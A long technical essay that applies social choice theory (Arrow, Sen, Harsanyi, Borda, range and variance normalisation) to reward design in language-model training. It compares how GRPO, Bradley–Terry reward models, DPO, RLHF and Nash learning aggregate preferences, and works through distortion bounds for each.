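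This zero does not by itself change a GRPO update. If the group contains only A, B and C, subtracting the mean removes the zero, and C gets a positive advantage as before. If the group also contains a refusal with a reward of 0, the refusal gets the largest advantage. C's reward of −1.3 is still above the group mean of about −1.7, so C also gets a positive advantage, though a smaller one, until refusals become common enough to raise the mean above −1.3.

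This is consistent with Whitfill and Slocum's theorem. A refusal is a response to the prompt, so the choice between refusing and answering depends on the difference between their scores, which stays the same if every score for that prompt shifts by the same amount. Relative training can therefore teach a model when to refuse, provided that the candidate sets include refusals and the judges score them sensibly against the alternatives. A system that must decide for itself whether its best attempt is good enough to release has no such comparison, so it needs a score whose zero is still meaningful after training.

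## What social choice theory proves about intensity and comparison between people

Social choice theory studies how to combine several people's preferences into one ranking. Relative rewards lose two kinds of information, a meaningful zero and preference intensity. Social choice theorems show which ways of combining preferences become impossible without each.

Suppose three people must choose between two options, A and B. The numbers below are *utilities*, which measure how good each option is for each person.

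| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Person 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Person 3 | −5 | 5 |

Suppose two people each prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility, and a third prefers B to A by 10. A wins a majority vote, while B's total utility is 8 units higher. The total reflects how much the third person would lose under A, but it makes sense only if one unit of utility means the same for all three people.

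### Arrow's theorem

Arrow (1950), in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, assumed that utility "is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics", so he represented each person's preferences only as a ranking. In his opening example, three voters rank disarmament (X), cold war (Y) and hot war (Z). Voter 1 ranks them X, Y, Z, voter 2 ranks them Y, Z, X, and voter 3 ranks them Z, X, Y. Different majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so majority voting produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

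Arrow showed that the difficulty is general. In the form now usual, his theorem concerns any choice among three or more options by a finite number of people. No rule for turning their rankings into a collective ranking meets all four of these conditions:

- **Unlimited domain.** The rule gives a consistent collective ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- **Pareto.** If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
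- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third.
- **No dictator.** There is no person whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

A standard proof starts with the whole population, which gets its way whenever everyone agrees, by the Pareto condition, and then shows that any group of two or more with this power contains a smaller group with the same power. Suppose there are three voters, and voters 1 and 2 always get their way when they agree. Both prefer Y to Z, so Y ranks above Z collectively. If X also ranks above Z, voter 1 has prevailed alone, because the other two prefer Z to X. Otherwise X ranks below Y, and voter 2 has prevailed alone, because the other two prefer X to Y. By independence, whoever prevailed would do so whenever the voters split the same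 way on that pair. A further step, using the Pareto condition and independence again, extends this power to every pair of options. Repeating the argument shrinks the group until it contains one person, who is a dictator.

With only two options, majority rule meets all four conditions, so the theorem gives no reason to reject it in the example of A and B. The complaint there is that majority rule ignores how much person 3 would lose.

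### Cardinal utilities without a common scale

Rankings discard preference intensity, which cardinal utilities include. Economists usually derive cardinal utilities from choices between lotteries. If someone is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of X and a 30% chance of Z, then Y lies 70% of the way from Z to X on that person's scale. These von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities allow comparisons between one person's gains. They don't allow comparisons between different people's gains, because each person's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, and nothing connects one person's unit with another's.

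Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds for utilities when each person's zero and unit are arbitrary. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a short proof. Because the zero and unit are arbitrary, shifting or stretching one person's scale must leave the collective ranking unchanged. Independence limits us to two options at a time, so each person contributes only two numbers. A suitable stretch and shift can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, multiplying person 3's utilities of −5 and 5 by 0.1 and adding 0.5 turns them into 0 and 1. The collective ranking can therefore depend only on the order of each person's two numbers, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

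D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) note in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* that comparing two gains on one person's scale takes at least three utilities, and a pair of options has only two. GRPO loses the size of reward differences in groups of two for the same reason.

### Comparable units and comparable levels

Blackorby and Bossert see comparisons between people as the most promising way out. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, separates comparisons of gains, such as judging which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket, from comparisons of levels, such as judging who is worst off. Either kind may be possible without the other.

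Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, treats conditions on collective rules as ways of excluding some information. If two sets of utilities differ only in the excluded information, the rule must produce the same ranking for both. D'Aspremont and Gevers classify rules by which changes to people's utilities must leave the ranking unchanged. In the table, u is a person's utility, every multiplier is positive, and a subscript i marks a number that may differ from person to person.

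| What people's scales have in common | Changes that must make no difference | Possible comparisons between people | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | u becomes βᵢu + αᵢ | None | Dictatorship |
| Units | u becomes βu + αᵢ | Whose gain is larger | The sum of utilities |
| Levels | The same increasing function applied to everyone's utilities | Who is better off | Leximin |
| Units and levels | u becomes βu + α | Both | The sum, leximin |

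*Leximin* favours the option whose worst-off person is better off, and breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off. The results in the last column assume independence and a stronger Pareto condition, under which an option ranks higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Below the first row, they also assume that swapping two people's utilities makes no difference. Leximin needs two further conditions: people who are indifferent between all the options must not affect the result, and the rule must not be leximin's mirror image, which favours the best-off. These conditions also apply in the last row, where they leave little besides leximin and rules that favour the larger sum, which can break ties between equal sums in different ways.

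The sum needs only comparable units, for the same reason that average reward across prompts does: separate shifts change the totals for A and B equally, but separate multipliers can reverse their order. Finding the worst-off person is another matter, since it means comparing person 1's level directly with person 3's, and separate shifts can change which is lower. The example shows both effects:

| Rule | Original utilities | Person 3's utilities raised by 20 | Person 3's utilities divided by 10 |
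|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | A | A | A |
| Larger sum | B (17 against 9) | B (37 against 29) | A (13.5 against 12.5) |
| Better for the worst-off person | B (5 against −5) | A (7 against 6) | B (0.5 against −0.5) |

D'Aspremont and Gevers also prove the converse, that the sum is the only acceptable rule when people's scales share nothing but units. For example, suppose option A gives two people utilities of 2 and 5, and option B gives them 3 and 4. Because the scales share only units, the ranking must stay the same if we subtract 2 from the first person's utilities and 4 from the second person's. Option A then gives 0 and 1, and option B gives 1 and 0. The options now differ only in who gets which utility, so they rank equally. Options with equal sums are therefore equally good. If one option has a larger sum, we could make someone worse off under it until the sums were equal. It would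 then be as good as the other option, so it must have been better before the change.

As d'Aspremont and Gevers remark, utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of utilities, regardless of how utility levels are distributed. The assumption about comparability builds this in, because a rule that must give the same answer after each person's utilities are shifted by a different amount cannot favour the worst-off. The shifts can change who is worst off.

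D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that, without common units, a common zero adds nothing if it can move for everyone at once. For example, we can subtract 10 from everyone's utilities, double person 1's, add 10 to everyone's, and halve person 1's. Each step keeps the zero common, but person 1's utilities end up 5 lower while everyone else's are unchanged. Repeating such steps can shift each person's scale separately. This doesn't work if zero has a fixed meaning, such as "just acceptable", because adding or subtracting would change that meaning.

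### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 John Harsanyi reached a sum by a different route, without assuming at the start that people's utilities are comparable. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, set out a version of his theorem. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and so do the collective preferences. The strong Pareto condition holds. For each person, there is also some pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not. Then

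collective utility = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

where the weights w are positive and, once we have chosen a scale for each utility, unique.

The Pareto condition implies that if two lotteries give each person the same utility, they are equally good collectively. Collective utility therefore depends only on individual utilities. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each person the average of their two utilities, and collective utility must average in the same way. Only a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant has this property for every possible mixture. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem about reward functions rests on a similar argument about mixing policies.

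The theorem does not determine the weights. If we divide all of person 3's utilities by 10 and multiply that person's weight by 10, the collective ranking stays the same, so a weight means nothing until we choose the units. In the example, weights of 1, 1 and 1 favour B, while weights of 1, 1 and 0.1 favour A, and both sets satisfy Harsanyi's conditions. Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, in which an impartial observer imagines having the same chance of becoming each person. But to evaluate that prospect, the observer has to put everyone's lives on one scale, which requires comparisons between people.

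Sen also objected, in an argument Weymark later formalised, that a person's choices between lotteries don't show that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure well-being. Cubing each lottery's expected utility would leave the ranking of lotteries unchanged, and if well-being corresponds to the cubed values, Harsanyi's formula doesn't add up well-being. Gerasimou (2026) notes in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities* that these utilities also mix preference intensity with attitudes to risk. A cautious person and a bold one might care equally about an outcome but accept different gambles to get it. Gerasimou quotes Arrow's later comment on utilitarianism: "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add."

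### Robbins's objection

The economist Lionel Robbins argued influentially in 1932 that comparisons of satisfaction between people have no scientific basis. We can observe that person 3 chooses B and that person 1 chooses A, but we can't tell from these choices whose satisfaction is greater. Introspection doesn't help either, because each of us has direct access only to our own mind. In a later passage quoted by Karni and Weymark, Robbins held that the assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

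Harsanyi replies that people's utilities differ because of things such as their genes, education and experience. If psychological laws connect these causes to utilities, then one function V(situation, personal characteristics) describes everyone, and we can compare two people by evaluating V for each of them. We know little about V, so we will make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. Harsanyi admits that some cases may be impossible to settle. If a group claims to get great pleasure from an obscure form of abstract art that we don't enjoy, we may never know whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

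In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparisons of utility between people by using a unit from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. This would give everyone a unit, but it would give more weight to people who perceive finer differences. Whether one barely perceptible step should count the same for everyone is still an ethical question.

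I find it hard to see how measurement alone could answer that question.

 

Karni and Weymark accept Robbins's point and make the comparison openly, as a value judgement about how to treat people. They need a rule for putting everyone's utilities on the same scale.

### Giving everyone the same range

Two shared reference points fix a common scale for cardinal utilities. If "useless" and "excellent" mean the same levels to two raters, then both the zeros and the units of their utilities are comparable. Range normalisation takes each person's worst and best options as the reference points and sets them to 0 and 1. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) show that adding up these normalised utilities is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions.

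The main change is that independence no longer requires the collective ranking to disregard preference intensity. Dhillon and Mertens argue that some such change is unavoidable, because how strongly someone prefers A to B can only show up in how A and B compare with other options.

The original example has only two options, A and B. Range normalisation gives persons 1 and 2 utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B, and person 3 the reverse, so A wins by 2 to 1. Equalising the variance also gives everyone the same size gap between A and B, so with two options either method picks the one that more people prefer.

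Adding an option C, worth −3 to persons 1 and 2 and −5 to person 3, reverses the choice between A and B, even though nobody prefers C to either of them. On the 0–1 scale, persons 1 and 2 now give A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, while person 3 gives them 0, 1 and 0. The totals are 2 for A and 2.8 for B, so B wins. B also wins if each person's utilities are scaled to equal variance. Normalisation recovers some information about intensity through options like C, so whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result.

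Karni and Weymark derive range normalisation by adding one condition to Harsanyi's. If two people have opposite preferences between two lotteries, equally strong on their 0–1 scales, and everyone else is indifferent, the lotteries must rank equally. In Harsanyi's formula, the two people's preferences cancel only if their weights are equal. The result treats people as if they had the same capacity for well-being. It also limits the influence of a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that they would outweigh everyone else's.

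Giving everyone the same range can also hide the most important fact about a choice, such as that person 3 faces agony and person 1 only a slight inconvenience. Sen also objected that the 0–1 scale has no special claim to fairness. Setting each person's worst option to 0 and the sum of that person's utilities to 1 would be just as symmetric.

### Giving everyone the same variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for equal variance instead. They mainly discuss how someone unsure which moral theory is right should weigh the theories, but they intend the arguments to bear on comparisons between people too.

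They object to the range because it depends only on the two most extreme options. Suppose there are ten options. One person values five of them at 0 and five at 1. Another values the worst at 0, the best at 1 and the other eight at 0.5. Both have a range of 1, but the first person's preferences will usually carry more weight, because two options often differ by 1 for that person and seldom by more than 0.5 for the other. Dividing by the standard deviations, which are 0.5 and about 0.22, turns the first person's gap of 1 into 2 and the second person's gap of 0.5 into about 2.24.

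In the paper's example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. The worst outcome on the utilitarian scale is ten billion lives of agony. Giving both theories the same range makes a lie as bad under the second theory as that outcome is under the first, so Sophie should not lie even to save her family from a murderer.

Two arguments lead from "equal say" to equal variance. In the first, a person's utilities for n options are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A person who is indifferent between all the options has equal coordinates and no influence on the choice. The straight-line distance from a person's point to the nearest point of indifference is proportional to the standard deviation of their utilities, so putting everyone at the same distance gives everyone the same variance. Other ways of measuring distance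 give other answers, and one gives equal ranges.

The other argument is based on how much decisions improve, by a theory's own standards, when the decision-maker becomes slightly more confident in that theory. Making this improvement equal for all theories again requires equal variance. If we count only how often the extra confidence changes the decision, and not how much is at stake, we should instead equalise the average difference between two options.

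Variance therefore has the broader support, if equal say is the right aim. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether it has any bearing on how theories really compare. Oddly, equal variance also gives someone with the faintest preference the same say as everyone else, while someone who is completely indifferent has no influence because there is no spread to rescale.

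We can also normalise either within each decision or across all the decisions that someone might face, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call *narrow* and *broad* methods. Narrow methods are easier to use because they require only the options at hand. But they treat every decision as equally important to everyone, even though a choice about whether to lie might matter greatly on one theory and hardly at all on another.

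Narrow methods can also produce cycles. If we offer Arrow's three voters two policies at a time, normalisation reduces each decision to a head count, and the majorities again prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

### Ballots with a fixed standard

On an approval ballot, voters mark every option they find acceptable. Suppose the approval threshold in the original example is a utility of zero. Persons 1 and 2 approve of both options and person 3 approves only of B, so B wins by three approvals to two. If persons 1 and 2 had utilities of 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, they would still prefer A by 1 but would approve only of A, so A would win by two to one. Approval depends on where utilities fall relative to a threshold, not on preference intensity. Approval ballots can also show that nobody finds any option acceptable, which neither a majority vote nor a comparison of gains can do.

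Counting approvals violates the Pareto condition. If B is better than A for everyone, but both are above everyone's threshold, they tie. A pass/fail reward has the same weakness, because it gives two correct answers the same score however else they differ.

If everyone uses grades such as "poor", "acceptable" and "excellent" in the same way, people's utility levels can be compared, but the differences between levels cannot. According to Blackorby and Bossert, a rule that uses only this information, treats people alike, satisfies the Pareto condition and doesn't jump when utilities change slightly must rank options by the level of the person at one fixed position, such as the worst-off or the median. In the example, the median level is 7 for A and 6 for B, so ranking by the median favours A, while ranking by the worst-off person favours B.

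A "none of the above" option puts the threshold on the ballot. Rho and Lee did this by letting annotators reject every response. Arrow's theorem still applies to rankings that include "none". A rule that compares A and B by how many people rank each above "none" violates independence, because it uses a third option. The threshold's meaning also depends on what happens if "none" wins, which might be a new election or, for a language model, a refusal.

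Voters may exaggerate when intensity counts. Suppose the three people score each option from 0 to 10 and the option with the larger total wins. Persons 1 and 2 get the best result by giving A 10 and B 0, and person 3 by doing the opposite. A then wins 20 to 10, and the scores show only how many people prefer each option. If scores had no upper limit, the person willing to write the largest number would decide the outcome.

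Ranked ballots also sometimes reward dishonesty, but asking people to report intensity can create an incentive to lie where there was none with rankings alone. Gerasimou considers a procedure in which people take turns, in random order, to receive their favourite remaining item. Nobody gains by misreporting their ranking, but when he extends the procedure to use reported intensities as well, people can gain by misreporting those.

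Paid raters usually have no stake in which response wins, so they have less reason to exaggerate than users who want a model to behave in a particular way. Honest raters can still use the same scale in different ways. Gerasimou cites voting experiments by Baujard and colleagues in which the choice of numerical scale affected the results.

### Raters and prompts in place of people

The theory applies most directly when several raters judge the same responses and each reports what they themselves want. Two raters might slightly prefer a blunt answer that a third finds deeply hurtful. If each rater gives one label, the blunt answer wins a majority. Labels on many responses can reveal more than a label on a single pair, for instance through the Borda count, which scores an option by how many others it beats. However, they do not provide a common unit for comparing how strongly different raters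 feel. Willingness to pay does, though it also reflects how much money people have.

The theory fits less well if the raters are applying the developer's guidelines, because their disagreements are then partly errors in measuring one standard rather than conflicts between people's interests. In that case, rescaling a harsh rater's scores may simply correct a known bias.

We can also treat prompts as people and policies as options. A policy's "utility" for a prompt is then its average reward on that prompt. Adding a different constant to the rewards on each prompt corresponds to shifting each person's utility scale by a different amount. Differences in reward can still be compared across prompts, but levels cannot, so the developer cannot tell on which prompts a policy does worst. A training objective that prioritized those prompts would need a common zero for rewards on all prompts.

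GRPO normalises variance across prompts by dividing by the standard deviation, but this normalisation is narrow because its unit comes from the responses in one group. In a group of two responses with rewards of 7 and 6, the advantages differ by 2. If a third response with a reward of −3 is added, the advantages of the first two differ by only 0.22. Option C had the same effect on persons 1 and 2.

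The comparison fails in one respect, because the unit changes as the policy learns. With a pass/fail reward and a large group of responses, the advantages of a pass and a failure differ by 2 when half the responses pass, by 3.3 when 90% pass and by 10 when 99% pass. Social choice theory usually takes people's utilities as given, and the normalisations that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer use a fixed distribution over options to keep the units constant.

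More importantly, even if we owe each person an equal say, fairness doesn't require a request to fix a spelling error to have as much influence as a question about a drug overdose, because prompts are not people. There may still be good technical reasons to equalise the updates, such as keeping training stable. Robbins's objection to comparing one mind with another also doesn't arise when a single developer weighs the prompts. The developer can decide how many spelling corrections they would give up to prevent one dangerous answer about an overdose, and weight the two prompts accordingly.

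## What pooled comparisons can and cannot reveal

Preference datasets usually pool single choices from many people without recording who made each one. A reward model trained on the pool gives each response one score, so it works as a voting rule, even if the developer never chose one. With enough data, that rule is the Borda count. It can rank a response above another with higher average utility, and for some populations no method could reliably do better from the same data.

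### A Bradley–Terry fit ranks by Borda score

The Borda score of a response is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative from the dataset. If a developer has unlimited comparisons for one prompt and lets each response take any score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses exactly by Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Write p(y, z) for the share of people who prefer y to z. If we raise r(y) slightly, the loss changes at a rate proportional to

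average over rivals z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)]

At the minimum this rate is zero, so the average win rate that the model predicts for y must equal the actual one:

Borda score of y = average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. This equation appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that the result also holds for DPO, which multiplies a response's probability by a larger factor the higher its Borda score.

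If everyone has the same utilities, the Borda ranking agrees with them. It can go wrong when people disagree. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of user judge summaries of three lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda score, because it narrowly beats each of the others, with 50.3% of the choices. Type B prefers the short summary to the medium one by 3 in utility and picks it 95% of the time, while types A and C prefer the medium one by 1 and pick it 73% of the time. Type B's preference is larger than the other two combined, but it moves the choice only 45 percentage points from an even split, while the other two move it 23 points each, or 46 in total.

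The ranking also depends on the mix of responses in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues describe three responses, here called P, Q and R, with average utilities of 4.5, 5 and 4. Q beats P 50.2% of the time, but P beats R 57% of the time and Q beats R only 52%. With P and Q equally common, Q ranks first when R makes up 2% of the dataset's responses, but P ranks first when R makes up 4%. More data won't fix this, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount. The Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition, so a third response can reverse the order of two others.

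The same thing happens with real opinions. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four answers as responses and estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda winner ranked only second or third in every group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, and a modest change in how often each answer was the alternative in a comparison changed the Borda winner.

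Language models make this sensitivity worse because they often produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-duplicates to the candidate set can change the scores of unrelated responses. One remedy is to give less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but this requires deciding what counts as close.

Two common departures from the ideal setting change the voting rule. If the developer keeps only the majority choice for each pair, the fitted reward model ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each response beats by majority. A real reward model also can't score each response independently, because all its scores depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe cases where every annotator prefers one response to another but a linear reward model ranks them in the opposite order, because other comparisons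 have more influence on the fit.

### The same win rate with opposite welfare

A better voting rule might find the response with the highest average utility, depending on what the data contain. Suppose people's utilities are comparable and lie between 0 and 1, and everyone picks the response they prefer.

Suppose 60% of people prefer y to y′ by 0.1 in utility, and the other 40% prefer y′ by 1. Then y wins 60% of the comparisons, but y′ has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34. Suppose instead that 60% prefer y by 1 and 40% prefer y′ by 0.1. Then y still wins 60% of the comparisons, but now it also has the higher average utility, by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.56. Both populations produce the same data, so any method that uses only these choices ranks y and y′ the same way for both, and is wrong about which has the higher average utility in at least one of them.

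Real people make errors, and the errors contain information. Someone who finds two responses nearly equal may pick either, while someone with a strong preference rarely picks the wrong one. Most work on this problem gives each person their own Bradley–Terry model:

chance that a person picks y over y′ = σ(β × (their utility for y − their utility for y′))

In this section, β measures how reliably people pick the response that is better for them. It is unrelated to the β of earlier sections, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. When β is zero, people choose at random, and as β grows, their errors disappear. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, suppose that a person picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. This gives a β of about 4.6, the value used in the last column below.

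| Population | Average advantage of y | y's win rate without errors | y's win rate with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer y by 0.1, 40% prefer y′ by 1 | −0.34 | 60% | 37% |
| 60% prefer y by 1, 40% prefer y′ by 0.1 | +0.56 | 60% | 75% |
| 60% prefer y by 0.4, 40% prefer y′ by 1 | −0.16 | 60% | 52% |
| Everyone prefers y by 0.019 | +0.019 | 100% | 52% |

Errors make the win rates differ between the first two populations, and the better response wins more often in each. Errors don't help with the third population, where y wins a majority although y′ is better on average. The fourth population has the same win rate as the third, but y is the better response there.

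Errors help only in part, because σ is not linear. A gap of 0.4 raises the chance of picking y from 50% to 86%, and a gap of 1 raises it to 99%, so a gap 2.5 times as large has only about 1.4 times the effect. If σ were linear, we could calculate the average gap from the average win rate. Halpern and colleagues note that with any nonlinear relationship, two populations can have identical win rates but different welfare, even with one prompt and two responses.

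Unreliable raters can therefore be more informative as a group than perfectly reliable ones. When β is small, σ is nearly straight over the whole range of possible utility gaps, so a large pool of erratic choices comes close to revealing average utility. If every rater chose perfectly, the pool would reveal only how many people prefer each response.

Giving everyone the same β is a strong assumption because it turns reliability into a common unit of utility. It implies that two people who choose between y and y′ equally reliably have the same amount at stake, so a decisive person with little at stake counts as having a strong preference. Edgeworth's proposal to measure happiness in barely perceptible steps resembles this approach and has a similar weakness.

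The choices also depend only on differences in reward, so they can't show how well off anyone is. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards (plus a constant) ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards consistent with the choices. D'Aspremont and Gevers derived the sum in the same way, assuming that units of utility can be compared across people but levels can't. Training a model to benefit the worst-off user would therefore require information that comparisons don't supply.

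### How much average utility a method can lose

If no method always finds the best response, we can still ask how far short a method can fall. Gölz and colleagues measure this with *distortion*, a concept adapted from voting theory. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users might get half the average utility they could have had. They analyze one prompt at a time, and the bounds below assume unlimited data.

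A ratio needs a meaningful zero as well as a common unit. Average utilities of 0.2 and 0.1 have a ratio of 2, but adding 0.5 to everyone's utilities lowers the ratio to about 1.17. The bounds therefore require a stronger assumption than comparing average utilities does.

If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

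This is close to 1 when β is near zero and close to β/2 when β is large. The proof builds a population in which the data don't show which response is best. Suppose β is 4.6 and 2.3% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 97.7% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.01. The few strong preferences balance the many weak ones, so every response beats every other half the time. No method can identify the special response from this data, so it will almost always pick an ordinary one, with an average utility of 0.0098 instead of 0.023, a ratio of 2.34. The loss is only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a large distortion doesn't necessarily mean that users lose much.

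*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this bound exactly. It looks for an equilibrium in a game between two policies, where the policy whose response people prefer wins, so it doesn't need to score responses. On average, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy within the same KL limit, which caps how far a policy may move from the reference policy. Without a KL limit, if one response beats each of the others by majority, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. With Arrow's three voters, whose majorities form a cycle, it gives each of the three options a third of the time.

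The guarantee takes only a few steps to prove. The chance of picking a response rises fastest when the gap is near zero, by β/4 per unit of utility. Over the full range from a gap of 0 to a gap of 1, it rises by σ(β) − ½. Gölz and colleagues use these two numbers to show that, for any two policies,

first policy's win rate − ½ ≤ (β/4) × first policy's average utility − (σ(β) − ½) × second policy's average utility

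Let the first be the equilibrium policy and the second the best policy within the KL limit. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side is at least zero. The best policy's average utility is then at most (β/4)/(σ(β) − ½) times the equilibrium policy's, and this factor equals the lower bound above. The argument holds for any reference policy, any KL limit and any way of sampling the pairs.

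Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) methods fit a reward model to comparisons and then train the policy on it. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. Without a KL limit, both always output the Borda winner. Their distortion is then at most the square of the Nash bound. For large β, it is at least about β, which is about twice the Nash bound.

| β | How often a person picks the better of two responses that differ by 1 | Nash learning, and the lower bound for any method | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO without a KL limit |
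|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

### When the data and the model don't match

RLHF can do much worse with a KL limit, because the policy may be unable to reach the Borda winner and then has to choose among responses that the reward model scores badly. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

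The construction uses three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. In an example with β = 10, one person in 5,000 assigns a utility of 1 to *b* and 0 to the other two. Everyone else assigns 0.1 to *a*, 0 to *b* and 1 to *c*. The average utility is therefore about 0.1 for *a* and 0.0002 for *b*.

Nearly all the comparisons in the dataset that involve a or b set them against c, which almost always wins. Most people pick a over c about once in 8,000 comparisons and b over c about once in 22,000. The few people who love b pick it nearly every time, which lifts b's overall win rate against c slightly above a's. The reward model therefore scores b above a. If the reference policy splits its responses evenly between a and b, with only a tiny chance of giving c, a tight KL limit prevents RLHF from making c likely, so RLHF moves almost all the probability to b. Users then get about one five-hundredth of the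 average utility they would get from a.

For this to happen, c must be over 20,000 times as common as a or b in the comparison data, although the model almost never produces it. Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are not independent draws. They note that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare anonymous models, fits the same Bradley–Terry model and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

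The original paper left open what happens when the comparisons use responses from the reference policy itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the original paper, addresses this case. It traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy, not to RLHF as such. It studies RLHF with *reward clipping*, which keeps the rewards within a fixed range.

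*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that, in one representative range of KL penalties, the distortion grows in proportion to β × B, up to logarithmic factors. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the two distributions, so a hundredfold mismatch makes B about 4.6, and a ten-thousandfold mismatch only doubles it. When the distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant times β, which is within a constant factor of the best guarantee any method can have. The paper's lay summary calls the loss "relatively moderate" unless the mismatch is extreme, and concludes that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down.

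The two papers are consistent because the exponential example needs an extreme mismatch, and clipping is an extra step that the first paper's version of RLHF doesn't include. For RLHF without clipping, the lower bound of about β still holds when the distributions match, so Nash learning keeps an advantage of at least a factor of two for large β. Both papers also assume that people follow Bradley–Terry models, and both give worst cases, which are of little use for estimating the average utility that a typical population loses.

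Developers have some control over the mismatch. The two distributions are close if developers have raters compare fresh samples from the model they are about to train, but may be far apart if they reuse a public dataset of other models' responses.

### One developer and many prompts

Ordinal labels can also be insufficient to identify the model a single developer wants, even if the developer has consistent preferences and never makes an error. Whitfill and Slocum prove this with the two-prompt argument given earlier. Two developers who disagree about which prompt matters more can give identical labels and still want different models. More labels don't help, because the two developers would agree on those too.

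The theorem depends on the limited choice of models. If training could produce any policy, complete labels would be enough, because the developer could choose the best response to every prompt without trading one improvement for another. When people disagree, by contrast, average utility can suffer even with one prompt and no KL limit.

### A second comparison from the same person

Pooled data do not record which choices came from the same person. In the earlier table, the third and fourth populations both gave y a win rate of 52%. Suppose each person judges the pair twice, with independent errors. In the third population, which has strong preferences on both sides, 85% of people give the same answer both times. In the fourth, where everyone is nearly indifferent, only 50% do. Repeated answers from the same people therefore show how divided the population is, which one answer per person cannot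 show, however many people are asked.

Asking each person to compare the same two responses twice may still not reveal which response is better on average. Suppose that 42.5% of people prefer y by 1 and 57.5% prefer y′ by 0.4, so y is better by about 0.2 on average. With β at 4.6, y wins half the comparisons. Now swap the responses, so that 42.5% prefer y′ by 1 and 57.5% prefer y by 0.4. The better response is now y′, but y still wins half the comparisons. In both populations, about 43% of people pick y twice, 43% pick y′ twice and 14% change their answer.

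A third answer from each person distinguishes the two populations. About 41% of people pick y all three times in the population where y is the better response, compared with 37% in the one where y′ is better, because people with strong preferences are the most consistent.

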